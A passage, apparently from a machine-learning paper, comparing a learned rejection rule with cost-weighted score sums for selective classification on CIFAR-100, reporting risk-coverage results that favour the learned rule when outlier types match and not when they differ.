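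With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the rule learned from a mixture like this one had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve on five of seven unfamiliar datasets when the mixture and the test contained the same kind of unfamiliar image. The advantage could disappear when the kinds differed. In one case, the network learned from a mixture that contained random internet images and was then tested on house numbers. The learned rule scored 0.289, while the cost-weighted sums, which had used no unfamiliar images, scored 0.223 with the norm and 0.204 with the residual.
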